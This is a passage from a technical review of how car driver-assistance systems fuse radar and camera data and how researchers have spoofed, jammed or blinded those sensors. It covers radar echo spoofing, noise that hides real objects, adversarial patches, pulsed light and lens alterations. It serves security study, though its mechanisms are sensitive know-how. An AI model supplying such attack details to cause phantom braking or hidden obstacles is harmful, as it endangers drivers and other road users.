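- The new software extracted six times as many objects from the same radar, with more information about each.
- It compared successive radar snapshots, taken every tenth of a second, with the car's speed and expected path, to separate real objects from stray reflections.
- Tesla's cars would record where their radars detected stationary objects. If several cars drove safely past one, Tesla would add it to a whitelist tied to that location.

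Once the data indicated that false braking would be rare, the car would begin braking mildly on radar alone. It would brake harder as the estimated certainty of a collision rose, reaching full force at about 99.99 percent. This is a graded either-sensor rule for radar. It would make it harder to hide an object by deceiving the camera, because the car could still brake on radar alone, but a sufficiently convincing radar phantom would no longer need a matching image. The whitelist would not necessarily stop such a phantom, because it makes the car ignore known structures and an attacker could choose a stretch of road without any.

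The announcement does not establish which rule ran in customers' cars. Tesla described a staged introduction in which the cars would at first only collect data. NHTSA's January 2017 report mentions the version 8 update and its improvements to automatic braking, but still uses the present tense for the requirement that radar and camera agree, possibly because it describes the cars as they were at the time of the crash. An over-the-air update could change the rule without changing the car's sensors, so a test of one software version may not apply to the next.

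### Unwanted braking in the Nissan Rogue

Nissan had trouble with similar roadside structures. Owners of the Rogue, a small SUV, complained that automatic braking engaged when nothing was in front of the car. In September 2019, NHTSA opened an investigation into 553,860 cars from model years 2017 and 2018 (*False Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2019). NHTSA and Nissan had by then received 843 separate complaints, including 14 that alleged a crash and 5 that alleged an injury.

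NHTSA wanted to establish the cause, but the available explanation comes from Nissan. The company told the agency in its *Response to PE19-010* (2020) that the system might detect certain railway crossings and low overhead structures as targets in the car's path. Nissan tied every false activation it investigated to a location. Its explanation fits what Tesla wrote about bridges and signs, and it suggests a radar problem, since a camera is less likely to mistake an overhead structure for a vehicle. The remedy in Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019) also involved the radar, which dealers were to reprogram along with driver-assistance components.

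It is less clear that the Rogue used a fusion rule. In a letter to owners, Nissan described the system as one that "uses radar to detect obstacles directly ahead" in the lane. If the radar could trigger the brakes without a camera, the false braking supports the argument for an agreement rule, because no second sensor could block a false report. If a camera was involved, the second sensor did not prevent the false braking, and the case does not support that argument.

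By March 2020, Nissan knew of 30 incidents in which drivers of the Rogue, Rogue Sport or Sentra alleged a minor collision. It had inspected 11 of the cars and thought automatic braking might have contributed to the collisions of four of them. Nissan reported far fewer complaints from cars with the new software, which it said improved recognition at the problem sites without weakening the system's original performance.

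Some of the design features Nissan cited in its defence would also limit the effect of a deliberate phantom. The car brakes less hard above 25 mph, releases the brakes once it no longer detects the target, and lets the driver override it with the accelerator or the steering wheel. None of these features requires the car to determine whether a bridge or an attacker produced the false echo.

### Projected pedestrians and road signs

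The Rogue's false alarms were accidents. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tried to cause false alarms on purpose, using images that a camera would record but that had no solid object behind them. They tested two products. The first, the Mobileye 630, is an add-on device that monitors the road with a camera and alerts the driver, but cannot brake. The second was a Tesla Model X, which had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. They tested it with two generations of Tesla's driving computer, hardware 2.5 and hardware 3.

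In the experiment most relevant to fusion, the researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed a pedestrian ahead, and the car automatically braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). A projected image returns no radar echo, so the radar should not have detected a pedestrian.

They then measured how long an image had to appear for the car to detect it. They projected a stop sign onto a white screen 2 m in front of the Tesla for durations from a single video frame, about 0.04 seconds, to one second, and counted how often the car detected it. The car detected the sign every time at durations above 0.42 seconds. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device, which also issued false notifications in response to road signs shown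 by a projector or on a digital billboard.

A last test, which Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, presented separately, put these durations to use. The researchers stood a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road as a stand-in for a digital billboard. It played a fast-food advertisement into which they had inserted a stop sign for half a second, in the upper left corner. The Tesla, with hardware 3 and Autopilot engaged, detected the sign and stopped in the road. (The summary on the project's website gives 125 milliseconds for this result. That is the Mobileye figure, so it is probably a slip.)

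| Test | Product | What the camera saw | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on the road | Tesla, hardware 2.5 | Pedestrian | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
| Projection on a screen 2 m away | Tesla | Stop sign, 0.04 to 1 second | Always detected above 0.42 seconds |
| Television in the road | Tesla, hardware 3 | Stop sign, 0.5 seconds | Stopped |
| Projection or billboard | Mobileye 630 | Road sign | False notification |

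Nassi and colleagues concluded that the Tesla treats the phantom as real when its camera and depth sensors disagree. On their website, they describe this more tentatively as probably the result of a "better safe than sorry" policy. The tentative version is closer to what the experiments can support, because the researchers observed the car's reaction and inferred the rule behind it.

The stop signs are weak evidence about how the car resolves a disagreement. Radar cannot read a sign, so a car that obeys signs must recognise them with its camera or a map, whatever rule it uses for obstacles. In the billboard test, a real television also stood in the road, and the radar may well have detected it. The Mobileye results show that camera software can accept a projected image, but the device used no radar, so they are not evidence about fusion.

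The projected pedestrian does show that a radar-equipped car on sale could brake for something that only its camera had reason to detect. This does not necessarily contradict the agreement rule that NHTSA described. NHTSA was writing about emergency braking in earlier cars with a Mobileye chip, whereas this was a later car with different hardware, driving on cruise control, and it slowed by 4 mph, much less than in an emergency stop. Tesla may have required agreement for full braking but not for gentle slowing, or for vehicles but not for pedestrians. It may also have changed the rule altogether. The published results do not show which of these explanations is correct, and one car's reaction at 18 mph is weak evidence of what it would have done on a motorway.

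The researchers told Tesla and Mobileye about their findings in emails between May and October. The detector they propose as a defence checks the camera image for signs of projection and does not use the radar.

### Tesla without radar

Tesla began removing the radar in mid-2021, so repeating the pedestrian test on a current Tesla would not show which rule the 2020 car followed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had explained the decision on Twitter that April. He said that when radar and vision disagree, one has to decide which to believe, and that because vision is much more precise, it is better to concentrate on vision than to fuse the two. Less than five years earlier, the company had announced that the radar should be able to override a camera that detected nothing.

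A car with one type of sensor needs neither rule. With the error rates assumed above, it would miss 5 percent of obstacles and make false reports in 1 percent of cases. Both rates fall between those of the two rules. However, an attacker who can deceive the car's camera can both hide real objects and create phantom ones.

Drivers soon complained of false braking in the new cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, after about 25,900 reports to the agency and the company. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane, often on a sunny road with shadows. Losing 15 mph in two seconds takes firm braking, at about a third of $g$. NHTSA identified no collisions and treated the problem as separate from AEB because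 it occurred only when cruise control or a more advanced driving function was engaged.

NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data aligned with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests a link, but NHTSA did not conclude that removing the radar caused the braking. It also noted that owner complaints rose around the time of news coverage and recalls. Complaints then fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after software updates in early 2022 and without Tesla restoring the radar.

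The opposite error has proved more serious. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, in an estimated 2.4 million cars. NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, even though the investigation covers cars built as early as 2016, when Tesla still fitted radars. The agency identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne material that obscures the view. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, in all of which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that an update to the software that recognises a degraded camera view might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis to examine whether FSD detects such conditions and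 warns the driver in time.

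## How can the radar be deceived?

Outside Tesla, most collision-warning systems still get distance and closing speed from radar. The radar calculates both from the signals that reach its antenna. An ordinary car radar cannot verify where those signals came from, so it treats any signal with the timing and frequency of an echo as an echo.

### Four effects on the measurement

An attacker can blind the radar, add a false object, move a real one or hide one. Blinding the radar means jamming it with noise that drowns out the real echoes. This takes less power than one might expect, because a real echo weakens faster with distance than the attacker's signal does. The radar's signal spreads out on the way to the car ahead and again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, as Ordean and Garcia (2022) point out in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*.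 The attacker's signal travels the distance only once, so its strength falls with the square. At twice the distance, the echo drops to a sixteenth of its strength and the attacker's signal only to a quarter.

An attacker can add a false object by sending a counterfeit echo with a chosen delay. An extra delay of 0.1 microseconds increases the measured distance by 300,000,000 m/s × 0.0000001 s / 2, or 15 m. For example, an echo that arrives after 0.37 microseconds instead of 0.27 indicates an object at 55 m instead of 40 m. Each nanosecond of error in the attacker's timing moves the false object by 15 cm.

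The radar calculates speed from the change in phase between successive chirps, so a stationary transmitter that imitates this change can produce a reading of 10 m/s.

Making a real object appear to be somewhere else is harder than adding a false one because the radar still receives the real echo. Suppose a car 40 m ahead carries a transmitter that imitates an echo from 55 m. The radar receives both signals, and the Fourier transform separates them into two objects. A program that warns about the nearest object in the lane, like the MathWorks example, would still use the real one. Making the car seem closer is easier, since a false object at 25 m would be the nearest.

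To make a car seem further away, or disappear, the attacker also has to suppress its true echo. One method is to raise the general noise level. The radar compares the signal at each distance with the level at neighbouring distances, and reports an object only where the signal is clearly stronger. The added noise raises this detection threshold, so a real echo may no longer exceed it. This takes much less noise than blinding the receiver. Another method is to weaken the echo by changing the surfaces that reflect it.

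### Keeping distance and speed consistent

A radar measures an object's distance and speed separately, so a careless attacker can fake values that contradict each other. A false object that starts at 40 m and appears to approach at 10 m/s should be at 30 m one second later. If it is still at 40 m, the radar data alone are evidence that something is wrong.

In *Who is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) placed stationary attackers beside the road and assumed that the attackers knew the type of radar in the victim's car. According to *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov and Wool, 2021), the target was an automated test vehicle based on a Lincoln MKZ, and the attackers faked speed only by changing the false distance from one measurement to the next. Komissarov and Wool object that comparing the false distances with the speed that the radar measures directly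 could expose the attack.

Tracking software is another obstacle for the attacker. The gate in the earlier example accepted radar distances within about 2 m of the prediction, so an echo that jumped by 15 m would start a new track. To drag the existing track from 40 to 55 m, the attacker has to move the false echo in small steps and give it a matching speed. At 5 m/s this takes three seconds, and the attack has to work almost continuously throughout.

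Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and also found that a false measurement causes harm only if it survives fusion and the later stages of the software. An error has to persist over several frames before it affects tracking. A single convincing false echo is therefore weak evidence of what a car would do.

### Transmitters that imitate an echo

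Komissarov and Wool designed an attack in which the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a radar pointing backwards. This radar receives a few of the victim's chirps, calculates when the next ones will start, and transmits its own copies with a chosen timing and phase. Because the chirps come at regular intervals, it can send a copy early as well as late, so the false object can appear nearer to the victim than the transmitter is.

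The attack was tested in two scenarios, 15 times each. In the first, the victim's radar measured a car 60 m ahead braking at 10 m/s², and the gap closed in about 3.5 seconds. In the second, the car appeared to accelerate away at the same rate. The measured distance and speed followed the intended curves to within measurement error and were consistent with each other throughout.

The experiments all took place on a laboratory bench. The attacker and the victim were software-defined radios, general-purpose devices that can be programmed to act as radars, connected by 15 m cables. An artificial delay simulated the 60 m gap. Because the signals travelled through cables, no real echo from the attacker's car competed with the false one. This matters most in the second scenario, where the attack is meant to make the car seem further away than it is.

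The radios also worked at about 1 GHz. A timing error that shifts the phase by one degree at that frequency shifts it by 77 degrees at 77 GHz, so controlling the speed reading of a real car radar would require much steadier timing. The attacker also had to know the radar's parameters and the true gap and relative speed. Komissarov and Wool expected the phantom stop would probably trigger emergency braking, but they had no car to test this on.

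Ordean and Garcia attacked a reference radar over the air at 77 GHz. The car industry uses this type of radar to calibrate and test driver-assistance systems. The researchers placed two identical units 4 m apart, one as attacker and one as victim.

Ordean and Garcia first tried to synchronise the attacking and victim radars by cable, but found that even identical radars drift out of sync because their clocks run at slightly different rates. Their wireless attack did not use synchronisation. A typical radar of this kind listens only about 1 percent of the time, so the attacker transmitted more often than the victim to ensure that some of its chirps arrived while the victim was listening. The attacker still had to know the main parameters of the victim's chirps, which Ordean and Garcia think could be learned from product documents.

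This produced several phantoms that moved towards the radar, but at only 0.016 m/s. Under the MathWorks warning rule, an object approaching that slowly would not set off a warning until it was 2 cm away. The hiding attack had a greater effect, with added noise removing most of the real objects from the radar's output. A corner reflector, a metal target that strongly reflects radar waves, remained visible to one of the two detection methods Ordean and Garcia tried, until the phantoms' stronger signals obscured it too. They reported no success rate, only that the procedure worked consistently on their devices. The scene was static and contained no vehicle.

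Both experiments gave the attacker the radar's parameters in advance. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023; presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2024) instead describes a system that estimates these parameters in real time from the radar's own transmissions and uses the estimates to attack. The system can add false objects and, according to the project's website, effectively remove or move existing ones in the victim's list of detected points.

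The paper says earlier researchers only added false objects, which is accurate only if Ordean and Garcia's noise counts as jamming. Hunt and colleagues ran their attack on a software-defined radio that cannot operate above 6 GHz without extra hardware. Their result weakens the argument that an attacker must know the radar's settings beforehand, but it is much weaker evidence about how a 77 GHz radar in a car would react.

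### Devices that return the radar's own signal

*mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a device that does not need to synchronise with the radar because it generates no chirps of its own. It receives the radar's signal, shifts its frequency slightly, amplifies it and sends it back. The false echo therefore pauses when the radar pauses, and it contains any secret pattern the radar uses to vary its signal.

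A shift in frequency can imitate a change in distance because the radar's outgoing tone climbs steadily. An echo with a slightly higher frequency than expected seems to have left the radar later, and so to have come from a nearer object. If the tone climbs 10 MHz per microsecond, the round figure used earlier, a 1 MHz shift has the same effect as a 0.1 microsecond change in delay, or 15 m. Shifting the frequency can make an object seem nearer or further away, whereas delaying the signal can only make it seem further away.

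The same shift also affects the speed reading. At 77 GHz, a Doppler shift of 5 kHz corresponds to 10 m/s, so 1 MHz would correspond to almost 2,000 m/s. The radar reports an ordinary but arbitrary speed instead, because it measures phase, which starts again after every full cycle, much as a wheel on film can seem to turn slowly or backwards. This speed would probably be inconsistent with the distance.

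Vennam and colleagues solved this by choosing the shift that gives the desired distance, then adjusting it very slightly to get the desired speed. This worked because a small change in the shift took the reported speed on their radar through its entire range but changed the reported distance by only about 30 cm.

They tested this outdoors. They put the device on a car 35 m from the radar and made the car appear to be 25, 15 and 5 m away. They also strengthened the returned signal as the false distance shrank, because a real object returns 16 times as much power at half the distance and a constant signal might look suspicious. In another test, they drove a Toyota Camry carrying the radar while the device stood on a tripod. They aimed to add 30 m to the measured distance and 2 m/s to the measured speed, and the measurements shifted accordingly.

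The paper gives a median "success rate" of 98.23 percent for distance and 97.34 percent for speed in the moving tests. These figures measure accuracy, not how often a car was deceived. The typical measurement was within about 1.8 percent of the intended distance, or half a metre at 30 m, and within 2.7 percent of the intended speed. The tripod also made one part of the task easier, because no vehicle at the true distance produced a strong competing echo while the device simulated a vehicle 30 m further away.

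The device cannot change the direction from which its signal arrives, so the false object always appears in the direction of the device. An attacker in the next lane therefore cannot put a false object in the victim's lane this way. The device also has no effect on a second radar that uses a different frequency band.

| | Komissarov and Wool | Ordean and Garcia | Vennam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
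| Target | Software-defined radio | 77 GHz reference radar | 24 GHz radar platform |
| Connection | Cable | Through the air | Through the air |
| Distance to attacker | 60 m, simulated | 4 m | 30 to 100 m in static tests |
| Motion | Simulated | None; phantoms moved at 0.016 m/s | Static tests and a moving car |
| Attacker must know beforehand | Radar parameters | Radar parameters | Nothing; device estimates them |
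| Result | Intended curves matched within error | Phantoms added, real objects hidden | Typical error 1.8% in distance, 2.7% in speed |

### Objects that change the reflection

Passive attacks need no transmitter. A flat metal surface reflects most of a radar wave in one direction, like a mirror, so its tilt determines how much energy returns to the radar. In *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023), the researchers disguised two small objects with many tilted metal faces as car signs and attached them to a car. They calculated the angles so that the car would no longer produce the pattern of strong and weak echoes that a neural network had learned to recognise. In physical tests, the network failed to detect the car in 93 percent of cases, including while the radar approached it.

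This attack works against recognition software, but the objects cover only parts of the car, and the rest still reflects the radar signal. A simpler radar that reports any sufficiently strong echo without identifying it might therefore still detect the car. Zhu and colleagues found that earlier spoofing methods using transmitters alter the raw measurements of distance and angle but do not effectively deceive a neural network that processes those measurements afterwards. The two kinds of attack succeed at different stages of processing, so an attack that works against one type of radar software may not work against another.

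A 93 percent success rate may also overstate the attack's effect on a system that tracks objects. If the rate applied to single radar updates and the failures were scattered at random, a radar with twenty updates a second would still detect the car 1.4 times a second on average. The MathWorks program confirms a track after two detections in three updates, so it would confirm the hidden car about once every five seconds, even without a camera. If the failures came in clusters, for instance at certain distances, the program would confirm the car sooner at those distances and might miss it completely at others.

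*MetaWave* (2023) describes another passive method, which uses tags made of specially structured materials to hide objects or create false ones. The paper is about millimetre-wave sensing in general, and car radar is one use of it.

### From test radars to cars on sale

The mmSpoof experiments targeted a configurable radar platform from INRAS, which also made Ordean and Garcia's reference radars. It operated at 24 GHz instead of the usual 77 GHz. Researchers can set the platform's chirps and read its raw measurements. In a production car, the supplier's own filters, tracker and plausibility checks process the measurements before they can affect the brakes. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, states that the experiments used commercial automotive radars, which is somewhat misleading given these differences.

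None of the three experiments in the table tested those later stages. They give good evidence that an attacker can falsify a radar's raw distance and speed measurements, and mmSpoof shows that this can work outdoors at realistic distances. It is not known whether the false object would survive the later stages of a production radar. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing and short evaluations among the main gaps in research on perception attacks in general.

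The effect of deceiving the radar also depends on the fusion rule. Ordean and Garcia doubt that adding a camera would stop their phantoms, because they believe safety requirements favour acting when even one sensor reports a danger. The agreement rule in Tesla's earlier cars was an exception.

In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, Yan, Xu and Liu reported jamming and spoofing sensors on a Tesla Model S, including its radar, without touching the car. This is more direct evidence about production hardware than any of the later bench tests, but it covers only one model, now a decade old. Under Tesla's agreement rule, jamming the radar would have been enough to prevent emergency braking, but a radar phantom alone could not have triggered it.

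## How can the camera be deceived?

Under the same agreement rule, an attacker could also prevent emergency braking by hiding the car ahead from the camera. The attacker could alter the scene, the light on its way to the sensor, the camera's electronics, or the input to the neural network that interprets the image.

Such an attack may change an object's assigned class, its estimated distance, or whether the software detects it at all. A collision warning depends mainly on distance and detection, since the driver has to brake for a lorry as much as for a car. A wrong class can still matter if the software uses it to choose the object's assumed height, from which it estimates distance.

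### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define it, is an input that somebody has changed very slightly to make a machine-learning system misclassify it. A much simplified network shows why slight changes can be enough. Suppose the network multiplies the brightness $x_i$ of each pixel by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and reports a car if the total is high enough:

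$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose also that the image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of one brightness level per pixel mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can instead darken every pixel with a positive weight by one level and brighten all the others by one level. Each change lowers the score by 0.01, so the score falls by 100 in total, although no human would notice the difference.

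A real network has many layers and is not a simple sum, but it behaves roughly like one for small changes to its input. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Researchers call an attack that uses such a copy "white-box". Carmakers do not publish their networks, so an attacker would more likely design the change on a public network and hope that it also works on the one in the car. This is called a "black-box" attack.

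The same method works on networks that estimate distance. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) made the estimated distance of chosen objects three to four times too large, for example raising the estimate for a car from 20 m to 80 m. They altered the digital image, so on the road their attack would require false-data injection.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues also targeted distance when they attacked openpilot's cruise control, because they found that lowering the network's confidence in the lead vehicle would not change the car's behaviour. This seems to conflict with the 50 percent confidence limit in openpilot 0.8.5, so they may have used a different version. A false distance can also cause a missed detection later. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), false input let a simulated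 car running openpilot get within about 2 m of the lead vehicle. At that range the camera software no longer detected the vehicle, and the car accelerated into it.

### Printed patterns and altered surfaces

An attacker without access to the car's software has to place a deceptive pattern in the camera's view. Kurakin and colleagues photographed adversarial images with a phone, and a neural network still misclassified a large fraction of them. On the road, the pattern also has to work at different distances and angles, so researchers usually print a conspicuous patch instead of making an invisible change.

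*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test in which a car drove at about 7 km/h towards a person holding a printed patch while a phone inside the car filmed the approach. Over the last 4 m, which take 2.1 seconds at that speed, the detection network YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for more than two seconds without a break, or nearly the whole distance. At this speed the MathWorks rule would issue a warning at 2.8 m, when the person was undetected. At 36 km/h it would issue one at about 25 m, so a failure over the last 4 m would come too late to prevent the warning.

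Other patches change the estimated distance to a vehicle. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which printed patches on a vehicle caused average errors of more than 6 m in real driving video. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024), the error exceeded 7 m for a car 7 m from the camera, so the network must have placed the car at more than twice its real distance.

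An attacker can also cover the whole surface of a vehicle. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent against three families of research networks, but the vehicle was a 1:18 scale model. The rates were higher in simulation, and the researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

An attacker can also use light instead of a printed pattern, as with the projected pedestrian that slowed a Tesla. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record, made a network classify a yield sign as a priority sign in 70 percent of outdoor attempts. This attack changes only how the sign is classified, so it matters more for systems that respond to road signs than for those that warn of collisions.

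### Glare, pulsed light and altered lenses

Early attempts to blind a camera with light worked only at close range. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey, gives an effective range of 50 to 200 cm for one such attack. Bursts of light could also disrupt the automatic exposure control, which took up to six seconds to settle.

Flashing lights on emergency vehicles can cause a similar problem without an attacker. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated this effect in *PaniCar* after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car with flashing lights on its roof, using the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran four publicly available detection networks on the footage.

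The networks detected the car in the Tesla footage with a steady confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but the confidence of three of them repeatedly fell below 0.4 when the lights were on. In footage from another camera, confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate as the lights. The effect occurred mainly in the dark and varied with the lights. Under blue lights, one network still detected the car with a confidence of 0.9 in 90 percent of frames, but under red and blue lights its confidence was below 0.4 in a fifth of frames. Adding tracking software did not make up for the missed detections.

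The effect of this on a car with radar depends on the fusion logic. The MathWorks program could maintain the track from radar detections alone, whereas openpilot, under its older rules, would not use the radar at normal driving speeds once the camera's confidence fell below 50 percent.

The study used commercial cameras but not the manufacturers' own networks, so it does not establish why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

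*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of pulsed light against the merging step in high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging. Many cameras produce HDR images by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merging them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. Merging relies on the lighting staying constant between exposures. Pulsed light can affect some exposures more than others, which may make the merged image too bright, too dark or low in contrast.

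The effect was clearest in a home security camera. Steady light raised the typical image brightness from 11 to 68 on the researchers' scale, and randomly timed flashes raised it to 82. The attack pulses lowered it to 9, making the picture darker than when no light was aimed at the camera.

The researchers also tested a comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot, in a parked car with the light source 3 m in front of the camera. The area of the image around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 percent of frames. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around the light. When an object stood ahead, openpilot's display showed a red, blocked path without the pulses and no path with them. The researchers could not observe what the software had detected, and none of their targets was a vehicle.

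HDR merging may not explain all of this. A camera without HDR also lost at least half its image brightness in 27 to 30 percent of frames, though the image rarely went almost black. In simulation, the attack's effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, and by day it changed the image by less than about 8 percent even at the closest distances. Domeke and colleagues did not test whether a radar would compensate.

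An attacker who has a few minutes alone with the car can alter the camera's optics. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this by placing an extra lens in front of the camera. A concave lens makes objects look smaller and therefore further away, and a convex lens can make them look larger and nearer. If a car is 50 m away and the lens shrinks its image from 30 pixels to 24, the size formula gives a distance of 62.5 m.

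The researchers tested this on a phone camera and a prototype automated vehicle with three distance-estimating networks. They report average error rates of 11.48 percent for concave lenses and 29.84 percent for convex ones. These figures probably measure how far the estimate missed the attacker's intended distance, since they then tried to reduce the error of their targeted attacks.

A lens of this kind does not necessarily delay a warning, because it scales the image and its growth by the same factor. The image of a car closing at 10 m/s grows by 4.8 pixels a second instead of 6. Dividing the image's size, 24 pixels, by 4.8 still gives the correct time to collision, five seconds. The warning would come late if the software combined the camera's false distance with the radar's true closing speed. Under the MathWorks rule, it would come at a real distance of about 20 m instead of 25 m.

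A scratch on the lens or its cover is harder to recognise as an attack. He and colleagues designed scratches that have little effect until a bright, compact light, such as a headlight, shines through them and produces a streak across the image. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the streaks made vehicles seem up to 32 percent closer or 36 percent further away, so a car at 40 m could appear to be at 27 m or 54 m. Real scratched covers of acrylic and glass also produced substantial errors. The attacker does not have to be present when the error occurs, but cannot control when a suitable light will appear.

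Lens attacks can also change the class that a network assigns to an object. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a translucent sticker on the lens made a network classify a keyboard as a computer mouse from most viewpoints.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Some cameras use motion sensors to stabilise the image. Sound at a suitable frequency can make these sensors vibrate, so the camera corrects for movement that is not happening and blurs the picture. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, a false correction of half a degree during one exposure smears the image over about 9 pixels. That is more than half the height of a car 100 m away but only about a seventh of its height at 25 m, so distant vehicles would become unrecognisable first.

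*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) uses a mathematical model of this blur to attack tracking software, which is weaker evidence than a test with real sound and a real camera. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a survey, also describes acoustic attacks on the movable lenses of variable-focus cameras. A fixed-focus camera without stabilisation has neither weakness.

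Electromagnetic interference acts on the electrical signals inside the camera, so the attacker needs no line of sight to the lens. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) used this interference to control the image down to the brightness of individual pixels, and demonstrated the attack by disrupting a barcode scanner. CCD sensors are most common in scientific and industrial cameras, while the infrared experiment used CMOS sensors because related products are common in automated driving.

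The known effects on CMOS sensors are coarser. *Anti-ESIA* (2024) describes lost pixels and strips of false colour, and cites studies in which such interference made a vehicle's perception software miss obstacles. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) illustrates the danger with pictures of a false white car and a traffic light of the wrong colour, but the researchers synthesised both.

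### Why many attacks fail on cars on sale

Most of these experiments measured the output of a research network. Traffic signs provide the best test of whether such results carry over to commercial systems. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported attacks that consistently deceived a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how widely such attacks work. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the recognition system, designed each on two public networks, and tried them on four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024.

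Some cars recognised only stop signs or only speed limits, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and network. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Only 2 of the 30 combinations hid the sign, though both did so in all three drives. The success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the researchers who developed the attacks tried them on unfamiliar networks.

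Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could memorise it. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with an independent probability $p$, then

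$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m, \qquad P_{\text{phantom}} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

An attack that works 80 percent of the time at each of five moments hides the sign at all five in only 33 percent of approaches. A phantom sign needs to be detected only once, so a 20 percent success rate at each moment produces a phantom in 67 percent of approaches. One of the three published attacks hid a stop sign in 57 percent of frames on average, but in only 10 percent of frames taken 5 to 10 m away. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would hide the sign from a car with memory 6.6 percent of the time.

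But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that showed no memory resisted all six attacks on it, and both successful attacks deceived a car that memorised stop signs. The networks in the cars probably also differ too much from the public ones for most of the patterns to transfer.

This second obstacle would also protect a collision warning, but memory would help much less. Software can store the location of a stop sign because the sign stays in place, but it has to keep detecting a lead vehicle as it moves. Tracking software usually keeps an object it no longer detects in memory for at most three seconds, according to Wang and colleagues. The MathWorks program does so for only a quarter of a second.

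## What can be attacked in the fusion step itself?

A car can warn too late even when its radar and camera both measure correctly. To combine their reports, the software has to match reports of the same vehicle, know how the two sensors point relative to each other, put both on a common clock, decide when an object exists, and assume how large each sensor's errors are. Khan and colleagues argue that this makes the fusion logic a separate dependency that an attacker can target.

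### Radar measurements from the wrong vehicle

Suppose the lead vehicle is 40 m ahead and braking, and the gap to it is closing at 10 m/s. A lorry in the next lane is 46 m ahead, with its gap closing at only 2 m/s. Software with a matching rule like openpilot's uses the radar track that best fits the camera's estimate. If the software compared only distance, the lorry's track would fit better once the camera overestimated the lead vehicle's distance by just over 3 m, which is an ordinary error at this range.

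The software would then have a precise distance and speed for the wrong vehicle. A 3 m error in distance would cause an 8 m/s error in closing speed, and under the MathWorks warning rule, the warning would start at 2.9 m instead of 24.8 m. Real matching rules also compare sideways position and speed, which makes such a swap harder, but swaps like this were among the causes of the openpilot crashes that Zhong and colleagues found in simulation.

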